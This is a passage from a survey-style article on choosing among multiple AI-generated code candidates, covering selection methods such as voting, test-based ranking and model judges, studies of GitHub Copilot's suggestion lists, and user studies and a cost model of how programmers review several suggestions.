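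Sampling more candidates can also lower accuracy when the selection method is weak. On MBPP, choosing the program that passed the most tests gave 70.8% accuracy with 20 candidates and 68.6% with 200, although the share of correct candidates was the same. A larger pool contains more wrong programs that might score higher than every correct one.

### Five choices can be worse than five random draws

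A selector that improves the first choice may not improve the top five candidates. On MBPP, Top Pass raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 from 68.7% to 69.2% but lowered its pass@5 from 81.0% to 79.6%. Five random candidates from the GPT-3.5-Turbo programs for MBPP included a correct one 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for ACES-O's top five and 72.0% for CodeT's.

In the ACES experiments on HumanEval, CodeT's first choice was correct on 78.0% of problems, and adding its second choice did not raise the figure, probably because the highest-scoring programs pass the same tests and are often wrong together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had instead taken one program from each of the best groups of programs that pass the same tests. With code-davinci-002, two programs chosen this way solved 75.1% of HumanEval, as many as ten random draws. A tool that shows several programs should therefore choose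 them from different groups.

### Choosing one repair for a software project

Changes to real projects are harder to compare, because different edits can fix the same bug and running a project's code takes more preparation. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes several ways of choosing among them. Agentless, a repair system, removes superficial differences between the changes and submits the most frequent one. Codev runs the change from one attempt against tests written during another. Voting has the same weakness here as in CodeT. *EGSS* (2026) points out that several attempts can converge on the same plausible but wrong fix.

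Other systems use a model as the judge. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), some judges score each change separately, which works only if the scores are consistent across changes. Others compare changes with each other, which avoids that problem but takes more model calls.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared five methods of choosing among the same 16 candidate changes for each SWE-bench Verified task. In their own method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a weighted checklist, with items such as fixing the cause of the problem and leaving unrelated files alone. GPT-5 then scores each change against the checklist without running any code.

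| Selector | Qwen3-32B: solved | Share recovered | Qwen3-Coder-30B: solved | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Most similar to the other changes | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5's own fix | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 judges each change | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
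| Checklist | 40.6% | 62% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect selector (pass@16) | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The simplest selector recovered about a third of the possible gain, and the best fell 11 points short of the full gain for each model. The practical value is less clear, because the judges were much stronger than the models they judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 77.2% of these tasks by itself in Anthropic's agent, so a user who can call it to write a checklist would do better to ask it for the repair.

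Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a selector for GPT-5.4 nano that combines both kinds of judging. Some model calls accept or reject each change, others compare the accepted changes in pairs, and the selector picks the change that wins the most pairs. If each vote favours the correct change with probability 0.5 + e, and the votes are independent, the probability that a majority of r votes is wrong is at most exp(−2re²). Many independent votes can therefore make a wrong majority unlikely even if each vote only slightly favours the correct change.

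Measured preferences can be small. For changes written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, e was 0.04 when the judge saw no project files, and the selector recovered 24% of the possible gain. On the same changes, access to the files raised e to 0.09 and the share recovered to 40%. By the formula, pushing the error below 5% would take about 940 votes per pair without the files and 185 with them. More votes don't help on a pair where the judge misreads the code the same way each time.

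Most of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano came from the first vote. With one vote per pair, it solved 75.5% of tasks at a total cost of $0.97 per task, and with three votes it solved 76.2% at $1.10. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, has a published result of 76.4% at $1.05. The settings behind these costs differ, but with eight attempts and a good selector, the small model roughly matched the stronger one without being clearly cheaper.

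## Studies of GitHub Copilot's suggestion lists

Researchers built most of the selectors above for experiments, but GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, had to choose programs for its users. It ranked up to ten suggestions in a panel from most to least likely to be correct. Outsiders can test these suggestions, but they can't see how many programs the model drafted, which ones the tool dropped or how it ranked the rest.

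### Five assignments, fifty suggestions each

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues tested Copilot on five assignments from a Python course. For each assignment, they made the same request five times and collected ten suggestions each time, for a total of 50 programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the assignment's tests, which averaged about nine per assignment. They compared Copilot's programs with 4,225 student submissions for the same assignments.

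The table shows the correct ratio, which is the share of programs that were correct. Top1 covers the first suggestion in each of the five lists, which makes five programs per assignment, and Top10 covers all 50.

| Assignment | Copilot, Top1 | Copilot, Top5 | Copilot, Top10 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number's place in a sorted list | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Check whether a birthday is unique | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
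| Remove repeated elements | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Sort people by age, oldest first | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Return the k largest numbers | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Assignments with a correct program | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With longer lists, Copilot solved four assignments instead of three, where an assignment counts as solved if any program is correct. However, the correct ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.36. (The paper prints 0.35, but the five values average 0.364.) Both results follow from the order of the list, since 52% of first suggestions were correct, compared with 41% in positions two to five and 30% in positions six to ten.

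The extra assignment was the one on sorting people by age. None of its five lists had a correct program in the first three positions, and only 7 of the 50 programs were correct.

Copilot's ranking helped select correct programs. The first suggestion was correct 52% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice among the ten. Perfect selection from a single list would have reached at most 80%, so the ranking recovered at least a third of the possible gain, although five assignments are too few for a precise figure. The first suggestion is the fairest comparison with the students' 59%, since students chose which programs to submit. The students' rates ranged from 40% to 79%, while Copilot's first suggestions were always right on two assignments and always wrong on two others.

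These figures are not comparable with pass@10, because Moradi Dakhel and colleagues' pass@Topk is a correct ratio, the share of programs that are correct. They wrongly describe pass@100 the same way. In one of their charts, pass@Topk rises with k, while the ratios in their table mostly fall. The charted Top1 values are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.13 for the three assignments with correct first suggestions. These match the numbers of correct programs (3, 5 and 5) divided by 38, the largest number for any assignment. The chart therefore seems to show scaled counts, which cannot fall as the lists get longer.

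### When every suggestion shares a mistake

More suggestions did not help with the birthday assignment, which asked for three separate functions. Copilot tried to do everything in one, and all 50 programs failed. On the age assignment, which asked for older people at the front, 92% of the suggestions sorted the list in the default order, youngest first. When the researchers changed the wording to "descending order", the share of correct programs rose from 14% to 79%, a far larger gain than came from reading further down the list.

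The tests also did not check one requirement. The assignment on the k largest numbers forbade Python's built-in sorting functions, but every Copilot program that passed used them. If the tests had enforced the rule, the average correct ratio would have been 0.32 at Top1 and 0.21 at Top10, and Copilot would have solved two assignments at Top1 and three at Top10. Most students followed the rule, so their ratio would have fallen less than Copilot's.

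Some wrong suggestions were close to right. An automatic repair tool fixed 95% of Copilot's wrong programs and 89% of the students'. The tool edits a program to resemble a known correct one, and a programmer with a new task doesn't have a correct program to use.

### Duplicates that the filter missed

Copilot was supposed to remove duplicates from each list, but Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found three suggestions with the same structure in one list for the assignment on repeated elements. Two differed only in a variable name, "item" or "i", and the third repeated one of these with a comment added. The researchers attribute this to a filter that compares programs character by character, so a program with a renamed variable counts as new.

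They found such duplicates by comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, after removing comments and names. Only pairs with the maximum similarity score counted as duplicates, so the method misses some programs that work the same way. For example, it treats two of Copilot's insertion sorts from another part of the study as different, although they differ only in where they measure the list's length and in which side of a comparison each value is on.

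The next table shows the results for the assignment on repeated elements. For the students, each "attempt" is a random sample of ten submissions.

| | Correct after 3 attempts | Distinct | Correct after 5 attempts | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 17 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Students | 14 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

Copilot's last two attempts added 11 correct programs, all repeats. On the assignment about the k largest numbers, the count of correct programs rose from 7 to 38 over the five attempts, but again none after the third attempt was new. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues stopped at five attempts because they expected more to produce mostly duplicates.

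By the same comparison, 54% of students' correct submissions for the sorted-list assignment were also duplicates. Short exercises have few natural solutions, so some of Copilot's repetition probably comes from the tasks.

### Correctness by rank on LeetCode

In *GitHub Copilot*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024) ran a much larger test. They gave Copilot 1,760 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, in each of four programming languages. They submitted every suggestion, more than 50,000 in total, to the site, which checked them against its hidden tests. If Copilot returned nothing, they tried up to five times before dropping the problem.

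| Language | Problems with suggestions | Problems without any | First suggestion correct | Any suggestion correct | Any correct, counting empty lists as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,735 | 5 | 59.9% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| C++ | 1,751 | 7 | 58.0% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Python | 1,284 | 469 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| Rust | 1,511 | 246 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 57.5% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's own percentages for "any suggestion correct" are one to five points lower because they weight the three difficulty levels equally.

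Reading the whole list raised the share of solved problems by 14 to 22 percentage points. On LeetCode, a programmer can easily find the correct suggestion by submitting one after another until one passes, but a programmer writing new code has no such automatic check.

Siroš and colleagues suggest that Copilot solved fewer problems in Python partly because its lists were shorter, averaging about 6 suggestions compared with about 9 for Java and C++, which left fewer chances of a correct one. Empty lists matter more, since counting them as failures lowers Python's score from 69.0% to 50.5%, below Rust's. The researchers suspect that beginners' code in the training data and Python's flexibility made it harder for the model, but they didn't test this. Some lists may also have been short because the model kept writing the same program, as the panel's header included the words "Duplicates hidden".

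The next table shows how often the suggestion in a given position was correct, pooling the three difficulty levels.

| Position in the list | Java | C++ | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 58% | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 55% | 56% | 61% | 49% |
| 10 | 38% | 48% | 44% | 37% |

Each row covers only the problems whose lists reached that position. Python's fifth suggestions look better than its first ones, but only 723 of the 1,284 lists had a fifth suggestion, and those problems may have been easier. The first two rows cover nearly the same problems. In Rust, the second suggestion was correct on 722 problems and the first on 682, so Copilot's ranking didn't help in choosing between them. In Java and C++, the first suggestion was only slightly better than the second, and accuracy dropped clearly only near the end of the list.

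All of these scores may overstate Copilot's accuracy on new problems. On five Python problems, Copilot's output included links to LeetCode, although the requests contained none. The model therefore saw text about LeetCode problems in training and may have reproduced published solutions.

### The same requests a month later

Copilot can change without notice, and another part of the course-assignment study shows how much its results can shift. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues made 21 requests for textbook material, such as sorting algorithms and search trees, in two trials 30 days apart. In each trial, they made every request three times and collected up to ten suggestions each time. A program counted as correct only if it passed the tests and used the algorithm described.

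In the first trial every bubble sort was correct, and a month later none was. For one way of walking through a search tree, the correct ratio fell from 94% to 17%. Heap sort improved from 0% to 9%. Averaged over the 21 requests, the ratio fell from 51.5% to 27.4%, and the number of requests with at least one correct program fell from 18 to 11. (The paper gives averages of 51% and 35% for the sorting algorithms, but these leave out algorithms with no correct programs. Including them gives 45% and 17%.)

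Random variation alone is unlikely to turn three lists of correct bubble sorts into three lists of wrong ones. GitHub may have changed the model, the ranking or how Copilot processes requests, but outsiders can't tell which. Studies like these can show what users received on particular dates and how useful the lower-ranked suggestions were, but they can't explain the results, and nobody can repeat them on the same version of the product. They also can't measure the underlying model's pass@10, because Copilot selected which programs to show.

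Comparing studies from different dates is just as difficult. Siroš and colleagues compare their first-suggestion score for Python, 55%, with scores of 34% and 42% from two earlier studies, and attribute the improvement to their larger set of problems. Copilot may also have improved, and their mix of easy and hard problems differed from that of at least one earlier study. Their score falls to 41% if the 469 problems with no suggestions count as failures.

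### Tools that return several versions of a change

Some newer tools run a coding agent several times on one request and let the user choose among the results, an approach their makers call "best of N". OpenAI added this feature to Codex in June 2025, according to Gülen's *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* (2025). This Codex is a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting for one to four attempts at a cloud task, with one as the default.

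Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a command that gives the same task to several models. According to Cursor's *Worktrees*, each model works in its own copy of the project, and the user chooses one result before any changes reach the main copy. With Mux's *Best of N*, a user can ask for three, five or ten agents on one task, and a parent agent then combines their work into a single answer.

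Some users have found their own ways to choose among candidates. In the forum post *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes generating four versions, pasting them into a chat with GPT-5 and asking which best fits the original request.

Whether this is worth the cost depends on how much the versions differ. In a thread titled *Cursor 2.0.x*, a user asked why anyone would run the same model several times on one prompt if the results would "presumably be highly similar". Someone replied that models can take very different approaches to difficult tasks. Neither OpenAI's nor Cursor's documentation gives a figure for how much the versions differ.

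In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) measured similarity in another system by having an agent carry out each of 72 real coding tasks three times from the same written specification. They scored the similarity of the resulting changes from 0 to 1, based on shared short sequences of characters, and pairs of runs averaged 0.86. On a version of the measure that counts only added lines, two successful runs of the same task scored 0.90, while changes for unrelated tasks scored 0.18. The specifications averaged about 7,000 characters, so runs from a one-line request would probably differ more.

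Pairs in which both runs failed were almost as similar (0.86) as pairs in which both succeeded (0.89). Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a vague specification leads separate runs to the same wrong solution. That would limit the value of extra attempts, but the evidence is weak because pairs with one success and one failure scored 0.84. Two changes can look nearly the same and still have different outcomes.

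*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares the lines changed in successful runs on 474 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with an average of about 82 such runs per task. Most of the changes remained after duplicates were removed. The paper warns against treating each distinct change as a separate solution, since two can fix a bug in the same way with slightly different lines.

For tools that use several models, such as Cursor's, the closest evidence comes from *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They gave 339 repair tasks to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. When two models both solved a task, their changes were identical apart from comments and layout in 16% to 37% of cases, depending on the pair and the benchmark. Renamed variables counted as differences, so the share with the same structure is probably higher. However,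 Peng and colleagues kept only tasks with a single deciding test that reads and writes no files, which may favour small fixes with one obvious solution.

These figures cover only correct changes. A second model helps a user when it succeeds where the first fails, which often happened with the three leading models on Senior SWE-Bench.

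## Studies of programmers who are shown several suggestions

A longer list is more likely to contain a correct program, but the share of correct programs decreases further down Copilot's lists, and a programmer has to read the suggestions to find a correct one. Researchers have observed programmers doing this in several studies, most of them small and most using tools that are now years old.

### Copilot's side panel

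In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people program with GitHub Copilot, 15 from universities and five from industry. Eleven had never used the tool. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a task, such as part of a chat application, while talking through what they were doing. Using a method called grounded theory, the researchers labelled moments in the recordings, looked for patterns and designed new tasks to test them. The study describes the programmers' behaviour but doesn't measure whether the list of suggestions led to better programs.

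When participants knew what to write, they wanted short completions and rarely opened the panel of up to ten suggestions. When they were unsure how to proceed, they explored, and 14 of the 20 used the panel for this. Three people always preferred it to suggestions in the editor. Five disliked it because comparing code in a separate window took more mental effort. One of them spent a long time working out how the suggestions differed and wanted the tool to highlight the differences.

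Five participants took pieces of suggestions instead of whole programs. One had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java and copied only the declaration. Another read the first suggestion closely, then searched the rest for a version that also called the right function.

Pass@k counts only complete programs that pass, not correct programs that could be assembled from pieces of several candidates. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework, in which six systems each proposed a repair for the same bug and all six failed. Some had corrected only the code that prepares certain settings, and others only the code that uses them. Software that combined the edits shared by several candidates produced a repair that passed. A person could do the same, so pass@k is not a strict upper limit on what a reader can get from a list.

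Participants also took repetition across suggestions as a sign of confidence. One participant, new to Python's networking library, accepted the first suggestion after seeing that several called the same method. Like CodeT's voting, this reasoning misleads when the model repeats a mistake, as Copilot did on the assignment about sorting people by age.

Barke and colleagues also observed an anchoring bias. One participant believed the top suggestion must be the closest to what they wanted, and another studied the first suggestion and skimmed the others. Pass@10, by contrast, counts a correct tenth program the same as a correct first one.

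### One translation or five

*Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment on the number of suggestions. The researchers asked 32 software engineers at IBM to translate two data structures from Java to Python, with 30 minutes for each. Each engineer did one translation alone and the other with help from a translation model called TransCoder. Half received one machine translation and half received five. Within each half, some engineers got better translations and some got worse ones.

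The researchers counted the errors in every finished program by correcting it until it passed their tests. The engineers made 946 errors when working alone and 763 with help. The share of methods (the separate functions of a data structure) that they translated correctly rose from 31.4% to 50.9%. However, logic errors, such as a wrong condition, rose from about 112 to 281. Many of these were probably errors in the machine translations that the engineers had missed.

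The number of translations made almost no difference to the result, but it made the work harder.

| | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Methods translated correctly | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Mental demand, out of 20 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Opinion of the number | 3 of 16 wanted more | 9 of 16 said too many |

One engineer said that "my mind was very stressed to compare all the options I had." The quality of the translations mattered more than their number. Engineers with better translations made 0.22 errors per line, compared with 0.40 for those with worse ones.

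This experiment is only limited evidence against showing programmers several translations. None of the machine translations was completely correct, and the best got two thirds of the methods right. In three of the four sets, the single translation had as many correct methods as the best of the five, so the extra translations added little. With 16 people in each group, the data would also fit a true difference of about 10 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also doesn't test the case in which extra candidates raise pass@k, where one candidate is right and the others are wrong.

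Weisz and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an engineer to review 25 or 100 alternatives, especially without unit tests. They also observe that under pass@k the person's job is to pick a correct program, while some participants preferred to build their own from parts of the alternatives.

### Five repairs that all pass the tests

An older experiment is closer to the pass@k case. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues gave 12 MIT doctoral students two bugs to fix in C programs. Six of them received five machine-generated repairs for each bug. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The other six received only the location of the faulty line.

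The students with repairs to choose from were no faster and did not produce more correct fixes. They used a supplied repair in eight of their 12 submissions, seven times unchanged, and most of the repairs they picked were wrong.

For one bug, the correct repair disabled a whole branch of the code. Students spent only about 3% of their time on repairs that made such large changes, so they largely ignored the correct one. For the other bug, two of the five repairs did the same thing in different ways, and both were wrong. Six students and two bugs are too few for a general estimate, but the experiment shows that people can fail to find the correct candidate even when it is one of five.

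Developers may expect to cope better than this. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) surveyed more than 100 practitioners, who generally said they were open to trying up to ten generated repairs. That figure does not measure how well they would choose among them.

### Alternatives that look alike

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants on programming tasks with security risks, using a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and 18 participants, mostly students. The ordinary assistant offered up to five complete suggestions. The other, also called HiLDe, offered one suggestion, highlighted the points where the model's alternatives differed in important ways, and explained those alternatives.

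Participants' code had 3.89 security flaws on average with the ordinary assistant and 2.67 with HiLDe. The five suggestions were often nearly the same. On a password-storage task, the ordinary assistant proposed only one insecure method, and every participant who used that assistant for the task ended up with insecure code. Five participants took a repeated pattern to be the standard or correct one. When the suggestions did differ, several people could not tell what the differences meant.

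Participants in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposed showing several solutions to counter bias, because comparing them would make developers question their first idea. The HiLDe results suggest that the benefit depends on whether the solutions differ in ways that matter and whether the tool explains the differences. The HiLDe experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the wider choice.

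### How long checking takes

The most detailed measurements come from *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), in which 21 programmers used Copilot and then labelled recordings of their own sessions. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity, including writing new code. Programmers spent an average of 7 seconds on a suggestion, including any later checks, when they checked it before accepting it, and 15 seconds when they accepted it first and thought about it later. They edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted first, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

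For larger choices, checking takes longer:

| What people checked | Time |
|---|---|
| One Copilot suggestion, often a line or two | 7 to 15 seconds on average |
| Two completions side by side | 7 seconds (median) |
| A completion with up to five alternatives | 36 seconds on average |
| Five small repairs to a C program | 21% of the session, or about 8 of 40 minutes |

The side-by-side figure comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used an editor extension to show pairs of completions to 1,642 users and recorded 11,604 choices. Chi, Chen and colleagues take the 7 seconds as a sign that users considered both completions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious with the same data and keeps only the cases in which the user chose the second completion, since people may accept the first without properly looking at the other.

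In a user study for *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants reported less mental effort when the assistant used tests to discard some suggestions, leaving fewer to judge.

### When another candidate stops paying

A simple model shows how these times limit the useful length of a list. Suppose that checking a candidate takes time r, a correct one saves time s, and accepting a wrong one costs time d. The programmer reads the candidates in order and stops at the first that looks right. They always recognise a correct program, but they mistake a wrong one for correct with probability w. If the next candidate has a chance c of being correct, reading it is worth, on average,

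c × s − (1 − c) × w × d − r

Reading another candidate is worthwhile as long as this value is positive. If c stayed at 30% no matter how many candidates had failed, every candidate would be worth the same, and the programmer should either keep reading until one works or not start. In practice, each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard for the model, so c falls.

The table uses the beta distribution from the earlier example of dependent candidates, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. Checking a candidate takes 1 minute, and a correct program saves 10 minutes. Each figure is the average number of minutes gained by reading a candidate after the earlier ones have failed.

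| Candidate | Chance it is correct | Reader makes no mistakes | Reader accepts 5% of wrong programs, at 30 minutes each | No mistakes, but half of later candidates are repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +2.00 | +0.95 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 15% | +0.50 | −0.78 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.00 | −1.35 | −0.36 |

The chances in the table are for lists without repeats. A careful reader saves time by checking the first two candidates and breaks even on the third. If the reader misses one wrong program in twenty, only the first candidate is worth reading, for the same reason that Stroebl and colleagues found that the best k is low when false passes do a lot of harm. If the reader misses one in ten, checking even the first candidate loses time.

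Duplicates also reduce the number of candidates worth reading from two to one, because the reader spends a minute on a program they have already rejected half the time. If they could spot a repeat at a glance, the second candidate would again be worth reading, with a net gain of 0.25 minutes. Duplicates are therefore harmful when they look new, like Copilot's programs with renamed variables. Repetition may also make a reader more likely to accept a wrong program, an effect the table doesn't include.

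For a reader who makes no mistakes, another candidate is worth checking if s is greater than r/c. If c is 15%, a 7-second check is worthwhile when a correct program saves more than 47 seconds. If a repair takes 100 seconds to check, about the time per repair in the 40-minute sessions, a correct one must save more than 11 minutes. The model leaves out what people learn from a list and the pieces they copy from wrong programs, both of which would make longer lists more useful.

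### Rival changes from coding agents

Codex and Cursor let users compare several versions of a change, but there seems to be no published study of how well people choose among them. In the closest study, *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and then had 16 test a tool for supervising several agents. Developers typically ran three agents at once, but on different tasks, so they were not choosing between competing answers. One developer had let agents do overlapping work in the same project, and found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

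The older studies can't fill this gap because they mostly covered short pieces of code from much weaker models and, apart from the survey and the logs of editor use, had between 12 and 32 participants each. Current agents succeed more often on the first attempt, but their changes can span many files and take far longer to review. The agents may also supply tests and explanations that make checking easier. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences on r, w or s.

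Benchmark data show how much the benefit of extra suggestions depends on noticing that the first one is wrong. Yang and colleagues pooled one change from each of six systems for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best system solved 396 tasks, and 443 were solved by at least one of the six. The other five systems supplied a correct change for 47 of the 104 tasks the best one failed, or 45%. Someone who reliably notices those failures needs to read the other five changes only then, which saves time overall if a correct change saves more than about 11 times as long as one review takes. Someone who can't tell has to review all six every time and gains a correct change on only 9% of tasks, so a correct change would have to save more than about 53 times as long as one review takes.

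Software can do much of this work. The program that joined the Django edits produced a correct repair for 426 of the 500 tasks. It ran no tests, took about 3 milliseconds per task, and left the developer one change to review instead of six.
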